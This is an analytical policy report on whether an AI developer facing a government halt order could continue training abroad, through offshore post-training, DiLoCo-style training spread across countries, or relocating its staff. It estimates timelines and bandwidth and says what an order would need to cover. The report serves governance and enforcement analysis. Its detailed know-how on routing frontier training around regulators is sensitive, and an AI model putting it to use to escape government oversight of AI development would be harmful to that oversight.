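Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters, on up to 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Its software can spread the pool over several clusters, but the run is better evidence that a team with only another company's base model can do competitive post-training. Prime Intellect started from a base model that Z.ai had pretrained, and it reports beating Z.ai's own post-trained version by 8% on a programming benchmark. This makes a foreign takeover more plausible.

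The largest public example is Composer 2, a model from Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, and Cursor trained it with GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. The ordinary processors ran hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines in which the model practiced programming. Cursor sent the weights through standard cloud storage to Fireworks, which ran the model on three or four clusters around the world to generate attempts at the programming tasks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that performance improved steadily throughout the RL run.

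Baseten now sells this arrangement as a commercial service. Its *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* advertises weight updates to independent clusters around the world in under 40 seconds, with customers keeping control of the trainer. *AuroraRL* (2026) points out that having several sites also protects a run from local failures. If a host government shut down one part of the pool, the others could keep going. Losing the trainer would stop the run, so an enforcement agency would most need to find that site.

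None of these runs is as large as a frontier developer's. But Composer 2 has more parameters than many openly released models, so model size alone doesn't seem to be a barrier.

### How computing divides between the stages

Until recently, pretraining a large language model took about 100 times as much computing as post-training it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more computing effectively in post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

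Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI improved its best models for 18 months without a new base model.

The split in late 2026 is much less certain. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training computing could grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining computing to an equal amount in eight months. Epoch AI expected that pace to end within about a year. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor used more computing to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model. This claim is secondhand and covers one company, and no frontier developer appears to have published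 its own split for 2026. Equal shares are a reasonable guess, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

Both stages together are a small part of developers' spending on research computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's computing in 2024. Denain and Wu found that final training runs were also a small share of research computing at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They add that experiments use chips less efficiently, so spending overstates how many calculations experiments perform.

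A developer that only wants to finish an RL run with settings it has already tested can leave most experiments behind. If it also wants to improve its methods, it will need extra chips abroad for tests. The tests are mostly separate jobs, so they could run on scattered blocks of chips.

### What has to move, and how long it takes

The developer has to copy the weights, the RL environments and the grader, plus the optimizer state if RL has already begun. This should take a few hours at most on a fast connection. The environments also need many CPUs, and a site built around GPUs may not have enough to spare.

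Suppose that a model takes 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and that RL accounts for half of them. The RL would then occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for about three months, the same as finishing a half-completed run. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, only about 18,000 of them would belong to the trainer and need fast links. A cluster of 8,000 Blackwell chips, the size that Moonshot has discussed renting in Europe, provides about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining chips, which generate text, could be spread over several other sites. More of them would probably be needed than this calculation suggests, because chips generating text usually run well below their peak speed.

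The table compares relocation times for an offshore continuation, in which staff can work from their old desks. The ranges are judgments that combine the earlier estimates for freeing chips and bring-up.

| Developer's position abroad | Post-training only | Half-finished pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Already trains there at the scale it needs | A few days to 2 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Controls enough chips but only serves customers | 1 to 5 weeks | 2 to 10 weeks |
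| Has to rent chips | 1 to 3 months | 3.5 to 6 months |

The estimate for post-training on rented chips is the weakest. It assumes that providers can deliver blocks of about 8,000 chips within two to six weeks, but the public evidence on delivery times comes from much larger deals. Rents for small blocks were falling in late November, which makes the assumption more plausible.

Bring-up is shorter for post-training mainly because the trainer is smaller and breaks down less often. Repairing practice environments that relied on services at the old site could take up some of the time saved.

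Security could also slow a careful developer. Every site in the pool holds a copy of an unreleased model and receives new weights every few minutes, which conflicts with the limits that Anthropic and others place on outbound traffic. Moving only post-training would lose most of its advantage in a full exit, because the company would still have to move its staff and legal seat.

### GLM-5.4 and the limits of an old base model

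A developer can improve a model substantially without training a new base model. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but much more post-training, according to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026). TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own programming benchmark.

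GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each refining the previous layer's result. Z.ai took GLM-5, which it had already pretrained, and changed it so that 28 of its layers run twice (Mynavi News, *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か*, 2026). The model does more calculation per word but still has about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

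Nobody outside the company had confirmed that when *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) appeared on the day of the release. Z.ai also admits the model tends to reason for too long. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the change added about 10% to the total training cost. If that held for a run the size of Grok 4, 20,000 H100s running in 8-bit could do the extra training in about 36 days. GLM-5.4 isn't a pure case of post-training, since Z.ai altered its structure, but it did not need a frontier-sized pretraining run.

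An old base model probably can't support this kind of progress forever. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would mostly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. He expects those limits to hurt post-training less than American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Those efforts would affect an American frontier developer less if it moved post-training abroad, because it could generate data with its own best models.

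Jaghouar and colleagues noticed another possible limit. They found QwQ-32B harder to train stably than a similar model built on the same base, and they suspect that its earlier RL was the reason. Repeated rounds of RL may therefore bring smaller gains and more failed runs. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that there is little data on how RL scales, and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3.

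If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI relied on one base model for 18 months, which is longer than most halts a government is likely to order. A developer barred from pretraining could fall behind competitors still allowed to do it, but its models would probably keep getting better for a year or more.

### What a halt order would have to cover

A halt order that banned only large pretraining runs would not cover post-training or reinforcement learning. The developer could continue both at home without breaking the order, so it would have no reason to move them.

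The effect of an order limiting computing would depend on what it counted. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, counting only the chips that update the weights would leave out more than four-fifths of the computing in an RL run. The limit would have to include the pool, wherever it is, and add up all the sites that work on the same model. Low thresholds are possible in principle. The US rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times. A frontier trainer might need 18,000.

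Amodei's preferred approach is to ban training beyond set capability levels without adequate safeguards. This avoids having to divide training into stages, because the ban would cover any training that pushed a model past a level, including RL on an old base model. But the agency in charge would have to test models during post-training, since a model could cross a level weeks after pretraining had finished.

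Stopping all post-training would also stop developers from using it to correct dangerous behavior in models already on the market. A government could exempt such corrections, but then someone would have to check what the developer was training the model to do.

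## Training across several countries at once

Developers can already spread reinforcement learning over several continents, as Jaghouar and colleagues did with INTELLECT-2, because most of the chips in such a run never exchange data with one another. Pretraining is harder to spread. Researchers have pretrained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, but with about a thousandth of the computing used in the largest publicly known run. If a developer managed to spread a frontier pretraining run across several countries, a halt order in one of them would slow the run instead of stopping it.

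### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary synchronized training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the weights, and no group can start the next step until all the groups have averaged their gradients.

If a model has one trillion parameters and its gradients take 4 bytes per parameter, each group has to send 4 TB at every step. With 30-second steps, the link would have to carry more than 1 Tbit/s continuously. Limiting the exchange to 5% of each step would require about 21 Tbit/s, roughly a tenth of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

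Chips within a group split up the model and pass partial results to one another many times per step. Low-communication training, in which distant sites exchange updates only occasionally, does not reduce this traffic, so each site still needs a cluster with a fast internal network.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

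1. All sites start with the same weights, and each has its own part of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps with its usual optimizer.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends that change to the others.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the result to the shared weights and start the next round from there.

For M sites, the average is:

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (site's weights after H steps − shared weights)

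If a weight starts a round at 0.50 and four sites, training separately, end at 0.46, 0.48, 0.44 and 0.50, the average change is −0.03, and plain averaging would set the new shared value to 0.47. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds ends up somewhat below 0.47. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging gave clearly worse models.

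The longer the sites train alone, the further their copies of the model drift apart. When Douillard and colleagues raised the number of steps between synchronizations from 50 to 1,000, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They settled on 500 steps. With eight sites, their model reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a model trained with the same amount of computation but synchronized at every step. But their largest model had only 400 million parameters.

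### The bandwidth a run needs

The average bandwidth a site needs to send its updates is:

bandwidth = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

The table applies this to the trillion-parameter model with 30-second steps.

| How often the sites exchange updates | Data per exchange | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4 TB | 1,070 Gbit/s |
| Every 50 steps | 4 TB | 21 Gbit/s |
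| Every 50 steps, compressed 150-fold | 27 GB | 0.14 Gbit/s |

A model with 3 trillion parameters, like the planned GLM-5.5, would need three times as much bandwidth in each case. A site could still send the uncompressed updates over a 100 Gbit/s connection and the compressed ones over an office internet line. Receiving can take more bandwidth than sending, because each site may download every other site's compressed update separately. With eight sites, each would then receive about 3 Gbit/s.

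The formula assumes that updates travel while training continues. If the sites paused instead, sending 4 TB over a 100 Gbit/s link would take more than five minutes after every 25 minutes of training, leaving the chips idle about 18% of the time. The method in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) avoids this pause by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them one after another in the background. It also rounds the changes to 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the combined bandwidth saving at 100-fold compared with ordinary synchronized training.

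*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) achieved close to the 150-fold compression in the table. Each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. The site saved what it left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes that kept going in the same direction were eventually sent.

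Compression can also harm a model. In tests at Google on a model with 2 billion parameters, rounding the changes to 4 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 2 bits raised the model's error by 32%. Covenant-72B also used 2 bits, and its record of unsent changes probably made that possible.

### Results from real runs

The first large training run over the internet produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 independent providers contributed machines on three continents, with up to 14 machines of eight chips each working at once. The run used DiLoCo, with 100 training steps between exchanges.

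Covenant-72B was seven times larger, and Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind. Up to 20 participants, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Participants came and went, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. When participation fell below plan, the team extended the training schedule to reach its target amount of text.

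Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes the remaining waiting. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a group of chips that falls behind or fails misses that round (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. The Google DeepMind article *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run used only 2–5 Gbit/s between regions and was more than 20 times faster than synchronized training over the same links. The team concedes that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a serious synchronized run would reserve bandwidth in advance.

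| Run | Parameters | Sites | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, on three continents | Training 83–96% of the time | Below Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20, over the internet | Training 94.5% of the time | Below LLaMA-2-70B on five of seven tests |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, distant groups | 12 billion | 8 groups in four US regions | About as fast as in one data center | Tested only on other models |
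| Decoupled DiLoCo, main quality tests | Up to 9 billion | 8 groups | — | Equal to synchronized training |

The LLaMA-2 comparisons understate how well the distributed runs did, because Meta trained both LLaMA-2 models on 2 trillion tokens, about twice as many as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B roughly matched a model nearly three years old.

The percentages in the table show only how little time the chips spent waiting, not how much the model learned from each calculation. The model learns less per calculation as sites are added, because its copies drift apart. In Google's tests on a small model, results were slightly worse with 16 groups than with 8. Google's paper also cites a contrary result from Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than synchronized training from the start.

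Google's approach loses less time to failures than synchronized training does. Failures take up much of a very large cluster's time, as Meta found with 100,000 GPUs. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, a single synchronized group did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for eight separate groups. So a developer might split up a run for reliability, even if it had no plans to move training abroad.

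### The distance to the frontier

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1,000 times fewer than Grok 4 and 2,700 times fewer than the outside estimate for Mythos.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found a similar thousandfold gap in training compute between frontier models and the largest models trained over the internet. It estimated that the compute used for internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the volunteer networks and small companies behind the internet runs are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

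A frontier developer already has the chips or the money to rent them, so that obstacle hardly applies. But nobody has publicly shown the method working at anything like frontier scale. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could probably be combined for much larger runs, though some may fail. It also expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can build more efficient data centers, but a halt order would change that incentive.

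### Sites linked by dedicated fiber

A developer that controls its own network can keep training synchronized, which avoids DiLoCo's loss of quality. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and take a step every 5 seconds. To keep each exchange under a quarter of a second, neighboring sites would need links of 6,000 terabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and add at most five days to a 100-day run.

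The difficulty is capacity rather than distance, since a signal covers 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds. The links would have to carry about 30 times as much data as the transatlantic cable MAREA can, so a run like this could cross land borders but not an ocean. Laying the fiber would also take far longer than a developer responding to an order could wait.

Large companies have already taken some steps in this direction:

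- Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained the first Gemini across several data centers, and Epoch AI says that Gemini 2.5 ran across several nearby buildings.
- *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, cites both Google and OpenAI for frontier models that combined computing from several data centers.
- In May 2025, Nvidia tested synchronized training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI.
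- Microsoft is building a network to let distant regions of its cloud train a model together.

None of these accounts describes a frontier pretraining run that crossed a national border. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses up to several gigawatts, because linked sites have more points of failure, are harder to engineer and need separate permits. Power shortages would probably push companies to link sites sooner than fear of a halt order would.

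### What a halt in one country would do

If one country halts its share of a run, the rest can continue more slowly:

new time to finish = old time to finish / (1 − share of chips lost)

Suppose a US developer trains a model with 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations on 200,000 H100-equivalents. It has 140,000 of them in the United States, 40,000 in a second country and 20,000 in a third. Halfway through the run, with 47 days of work left, the US government orders the American sites to stop. The 60,000 H100-equivalents abroad take 157 days to finish the run, so the order delays the model by 110 days.

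| Share of chips in the halting state | Time to finish a half-completed run | Time to finish a run that is 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 days | 9 days |
| 50% | 94 days | 19 days |
| 70% | 157 days | 31 days |
| 90% | 470 days | 94 days |

A developer with all its chips in the United States would be much worse off. By this report's estimates, it would need 3.5 to 6 months to find chips abroad and start training on them, then about three more months to finish on 100,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 200 to 280 days.

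Most of that difference comes from having working clusters abroad that already hold the weights, and less of it from DiLoCo. If the three sites had been training in step, losing the American one would have stopped the run, but the developer could have restarted from a checkpoint at the other two within hours or days. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other two sites would lose no time, provided the program that merges updates also survived.

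The 157 days could also shrink if the developer found more chips abroad. In Google's system, a new group of chips can join a run by copying the weights and optimizer state from an existing group. In tests on a small model, Google temporarily raised the number of groups from 4 to as many as 16 and saw no loss of quality. Nobody seems to have tested permanently losing 70% of a large run. Such a loss would shrink the batch sharply and might force changes to the training settings.

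Cooperation between governments would slow the run considerably. If the second country in the example joined the halt, only 20,000 chips would be left and the run would take 470 days, by which time the model would probably be well behind the frontier. The United States would need agreement only from the hosts with most of the chips.

### Costs and weaknesses of a spread-out run

Spreading a run across sites takes extra computing from the first day, even if no one ever orders a halt. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments by Charles and colleagues, says that a run split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to get the same result. If the penalty grows smoothly, three sites would need about 24% more computing and 20 sites about 80% more. At the rental prices quoted earlier, the extra 24% for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would cost roughly $300 million to $900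 million. Google's tests with eight groups suggest that the penalty may be much smaller for large models. If it isn't, few developers would pay that much to insure against a possible order to halt.

The more serious weakness is that the developer's company and staff usually remain within the home government's reach, as they do whenever training continues offshore. An order that names the company, not just its domestic machines, covers all its sites. The 157 days in the example therefore apply only if the order covers only domestic data centers, the company defies it, or a foreign partner controls the remaining sites and continues alone. A government can avoid the first case by naming the company in the order.

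Each host government also has to tolerate the work. If a run spans three countries, any of the three governments can shut down part of it, and one may pressure the other two. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete and nearly current copy of the model, so each host government could try to seize it.

Low-communication methods have made it more feasible to train large models on scattered hardware, and limits that assume a single giant data center will become less effective as the methods improve. But using these methods for a frontier pretraining run in late 2026 would be a large risk, because they have not been publicly demonstrated at that scale. A developer is more likely to spread its post-training abroad and keep pretraining in one place.

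## Moving the researchers and what they know

A developer that trains abroad also needs people who can run the training. In an offshore continuation, most of them can stay where they are, so moving staff may take almost no time. In a full exit, the developer has to persuade hundreds of people to emigrate, which could take longer than finding the chips.

### How many people a run needs

Author lists give a rough idea of the size of a model team, though companies often credit people who worked on evaluation or products as well as training. The paper on the Chinese model MiniMax-M2 has about 220 authors and the one on Z.ai's GLM-4.5 about 170. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026), on a family of open models from Google, lists 88 contributors with surnames from Aagnes to Hauth, so the full list probably has around 200 names. The teams behind the leading models of OpenAI,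 Anthropic and Google may well be larger.

Finishing a run takes far fewer people than designing one. In a discussion published in 2025, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more computing than one cluster could supply and that many streams of work had to come together in a short time, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. His colleagues said the model had taken hundreds of people, but one of them guessed that 5 to 10 people could now retrain a model as good as GPT-4 because so much of the work was already done.

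A large run needs experts on call day and night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position filled takes about five people once holidays are included. If the run needs six kinds of expert (servers, networks, storage, training software, RL environments and the model's learning), it needs about 30 people, plus some managers and security staff. Engineers who can cover two fields would reduce that number. A range of 20 to 50 people seems reasonable for finishing a run whose design and settings already work.

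| Kind of move | Experienced staff needed | Who has to emigrate |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore continuation | 20–50 to finish a run | Nobody, though a few specialists may visit |
| Foreign takeover | 20–50, from the partner or hired | Anyone the partner cannot find locally |
| Full exit | 150–250 to build the next model, several hundred for the whole company | Nearly all of them |

These numbers are judgments, and past projects suggest they could be too low. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the atomic bomb, provided for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

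A partner in the Gulf would start with some experience of training large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models trained by a university institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining that model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 230 times fewer than Grok 4. The institute's staff have managed a whole run from pretraining to RL, but at a much smaller scale than a frontier developer would hand over.

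### Who has to be on site

Technicians have to be in the building to replace failed parts, fix cables and maintain the cooling. At the rate Meta recorded, a site with about 100,000 GPUs would have 80 interruptions a day. If each took a technician two hours, the site would need 20 technicians a day, or 28 people working five days a week. The true number would be lower, because many interruptions need only a restart. The data center's operator usually employs these technicians, so a developer that rents a cluster abroad does not have to move them.

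The developer's engineers mostly work through a remote connection, even when the cluster is in their home country. Abu Dhabi is 12 hours ahead of San Francisco in winter, so small teams in the two cities could cover all 24 hours without anyone working at night. The developer might still send a few network and security specialists while the cluster is being set up, for example to check the machines for tampering.

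Remote work shortens the move but leaves the staff within the home government's reach. If only they know how to run the training, the foreign cluster would probably fail within days of losing them, even if the host wanted to keep it running. The cluster might last longer if the partner's own engineers had been working alongside them.

Some developers already have staff abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both have offices in London, and their staff there need no visa to continue working. The US government could press their employer but would need British help to act against them personally. It could also cut off foreign nationals in the United States, a problem that the US directive of June 2026 raised for Anthropic's foreign employees.

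### Permission to work abroad

The table gives governments' long-standing target processing times for common skilled-worker routes. The targets apply to complete applications and can change at short notice, so anyone relying on them should check the current ones. A dash means there is no firm target.

| Country | Route | Target time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Employer-sponsored permit and residence | About 5 working days through the government's combined service | Employer registered in the UAE, medical test |
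| Saudi Arabia | Employer-sponsored work visa | — | Local sponsor, verified qualifications |
| Singapore | Employment Pass | 10 business days | Minimum salary and, for most people, enough points for pay, qualifications and other factors |
| UK | Skilled Worker visa | 3 weeks from abroad | Licensed sponsor, minimum salary, English |
| Canada | Work permit under the Global Skills Strategy | 2 weeks from abroad | Offer of a highly skilled job |
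| Japan | Highly Skilled Professional | About 10 days for a certificate, then about 5 working days for the visa | 70 points for education, pay and experience |

Well-paid AI researchers would meet most of these conditions easily. The employer is more likely to cause delay, because a new company must first register and get permission to sponsor workers. In the UK, getting a sponsor license can take up to eight weeks. A developer whose local subsidiary already has a license can skip that step.

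The UAE also lets foreigners live there for a year while working remotely for an employer abroad. An American developer could use this route to move some engineers to Abu Dhabi without setting up a local company, although they would still work for the American company.

Visas should therefore take between one week and three months, and the developer can apply while it looks for chips. Visas would rarely delay a move, except to a prepared site where everything else is ready. Finding homes, schools and jobs for partners takes longer, and no government target covers it.

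### Foreign nationals in American AI

Some researchers could move without a visa because they would be going home. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-US citizens earn nearly half of AI-related PhDs in the United States. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) puts the share of international students among master's graduates at more than half.

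Figures on people already in the field mostly count birthplace or origin, which overstates the share of foreign nationals because many immigrants become citizens. An older Georgetown University study, reported by Hu in the South China Morning Post, found that 59% of computer scientists with PhDs working in the US were born abroad. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* says top AI researchers in the US are 38% Chinese, 37% American and 25% other by origin. Index.vn dates the Chinese share to 2022. The frontier developers do not appear to publish their staff's citizenship. If their researchers have a similar mix of origins, foreign nationals could plausibly make up a third to a half of them.

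Because these researchers are not US citizens, the US government has more hold over them than over citizens while they remain in the country, but would have less once they left. Someone on a visa tied to an employer can lose the right to stay, and may not get back in after leaving. A Chinese researcher might also be unwelcome at a Gulf data center whose owner depends on American chip licenses.

Political pressure alone has not driven many Chinese researchers out of the US. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. Yet Matt Sheehan, an analyst who helped write two studies of the subject, says top researchers from China stay in the US "despite all the tensions and obstacles" (The Star, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025).

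### Whether the staff would go

Nobody seems to have asked the staff of frontier developers whether they would move abroad to continue a halted project. The closest evidence is about scientists in other fields, who have faced funding cuts since 2025.

- In a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, 13% said their labs had lost researchers to other countries, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute.
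- Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026) reports that physicists who finished their PhDs in 2025 left at the highest rate in 30 years.
- The same article says early-career biomedical scientists were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in the US than they remembered being six months earlier.

These people left over one or two years, mostly one at a time and for jobs that foreign universities had created to attract them. Even after a severe shock to American science, most labs in the first survey reported no such loss. AI researchers are better paid and would have more to give up. But a halt order would take away the work many of them came to do, and if it covered every developer, they might struggle to find similar work at home.

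In the best-known case of AI staff threatening to leave together, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join him at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned the same week. The letter is good evidence that nearly all of a frontier developer's staff can agree on a plan over a weekend and that many will follow a leader they trust.

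The letter is much weaker evidence about whether employees would move to another country. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, and the employees could have accepted without breaking the law. Most could also have stayed in the same city and kept their children in the same schools. They gave up little by signing, and some may have signed because their colleagues had. Many also held shares whose value depended on keeping the company together. After a halt order, though, they might have to leave the US and risk prosecution, and their shares could lose much of their value if investors stayed behind.

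The staff also agreed about the cause in 2023, but they might not agree about a halt. In 2026, AI employees wrote a letter asking for development to be paced. People who want slower progress are unlikely to emigrate to escape a slowdown, although someone who signed the letter might still oppose a particular government order.

A developer needs at least one expert from each specialty to move, but not everyone. Suppose a full exit depends on 15 specialties with four experts in each, and all the experts decide independently. If each expert has a 30% chance of going, the chance that at least one goes from every specialty is only 2%. If each has a 60% chance of going, it rises to 68%. In practice, colleagues would influence one another, which makes both a mass departure and a mass refusal more likely than this calculation implies. The developer could fill some gaps by hiring, but that takes time.

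The home government can also try to stop people from leaving. China has restricted travel by some AI staff, notably at the start-up Manus.

### What documents leave out

If some experts stay behind, the others need to replace what those people knew. Some of it will be in code, manuals and logs. The rest is tacit knowledge, which the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today, define as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can.

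*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser first made in Canada. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and five in North America. None of them had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned through visits, phone calls or taking on someone who had done it before. Four of the 12 links through which the skill spread were long-term moves of people. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

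The missing knowledge was often mundane. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins explained that people working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser knew to mount the capacitor close to the top electrode. Another laboratory thought the electrodes had to be machined with extreme precision and couldn't do it, while an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

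The delay can be far longer. Collins (2001) reported in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating, partly because they lacked the Russians' skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb, but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* covers this history at length.

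These durations do not transfer to AI. Both countries also had to produce the plutonium, and the British program was short of resources. MacKenzie warns against concluding that a bomb takes any fixed number of months or years to design. As far as anyone knows, the countries in his account succeeded with their first tests, which suggests that a capable team can rebuild the missing skill. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a program but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

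AI training should be easier to transfer than either technology. A developer can copy its software exactly, and engineers can test a change within minutes, whereas bomb designers had only a few tests. Dennis also points out that a technique requires less tacit knowledge as it matures. Copying DNA once took a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Standard training frameworks have similarly reduced the tacit knowledge needed for parts of AI training.

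Some of the skill is unwritten and stays with the people who have it. *K2-Horizon* reports that an RL recipe for mathematics left its smallest model's answers with too little variety, so training alternated between mathematics and programming instead. Long training on extended tasks made the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models fall into repetitive loops, which took another stage of training to fix. Engineers who had only the original recipe would have had to discover these problems themselves. A frontier developer has thousands of such lessons, and it has little reason to write them all down while the people who learned them still work there.

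### Laboratories rebuilt by hired teams

Meta's recent history suggests how long a strong new team needs when it starts over. In June 2025 the company announced Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, after paying $14.3 billion for 49% of his data company, Scale AI. Wang wrote that the team rebuilt its infrastructure, model architecture and data pipelines from scratch in nine months (The Next Web, 2026). The resulting model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and daily.dev ranked it fourth on one index of model ability. An improved version followed three months later (Fortune, 2026).

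Some other companies have been faster and some slower. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers from rival companies and had a first model about eight months later, though it was well behind the best. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024 and presented its first large model trained entirely in-house 17 months later.

Nine months is probably too long an estimate for a developer that moves with its own code and most of its experts, because Meta chose to redesign its models and had to pretrain a new one. It might be too short for a partner that inherits only the weights, since Meta already had chips, money and thousands of engineers, and could hire openly from its competitors. Experienced people can apparently rebuild a frontier developer's methods in under a year, but those who do it quickly have seen it done before. A government that wanted to prevent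 a foreign takeover would therefore care at least as much about who went to work for the partner as about which manuals it had.

The Singaporean researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. That would make a full exit harder, because it also needs the mid-career engineers, who often know best how to keep a cluster running.

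### Whether AI agents can replace missing staff

AI agents could make a move easier by doing the work of people who stay behind. How much they help depends on how much of the work they can do:

people needed = original number × (1 − share of work agents can do + share / speedup on that work)

Suppose finishing a run takes 40 people. If agents make half of the work five times faster, the developer needs 24. If they make 80% of it ten times faster, it needs 11. Eleven people can keep only two positions filled day and night, so the team would also have to trust agents to deal with many faults unsupervised. The share of the work that agents can speed up matters more than how much they speed it up, because the developer would still need 20 people even if agents did half of the work instantly.

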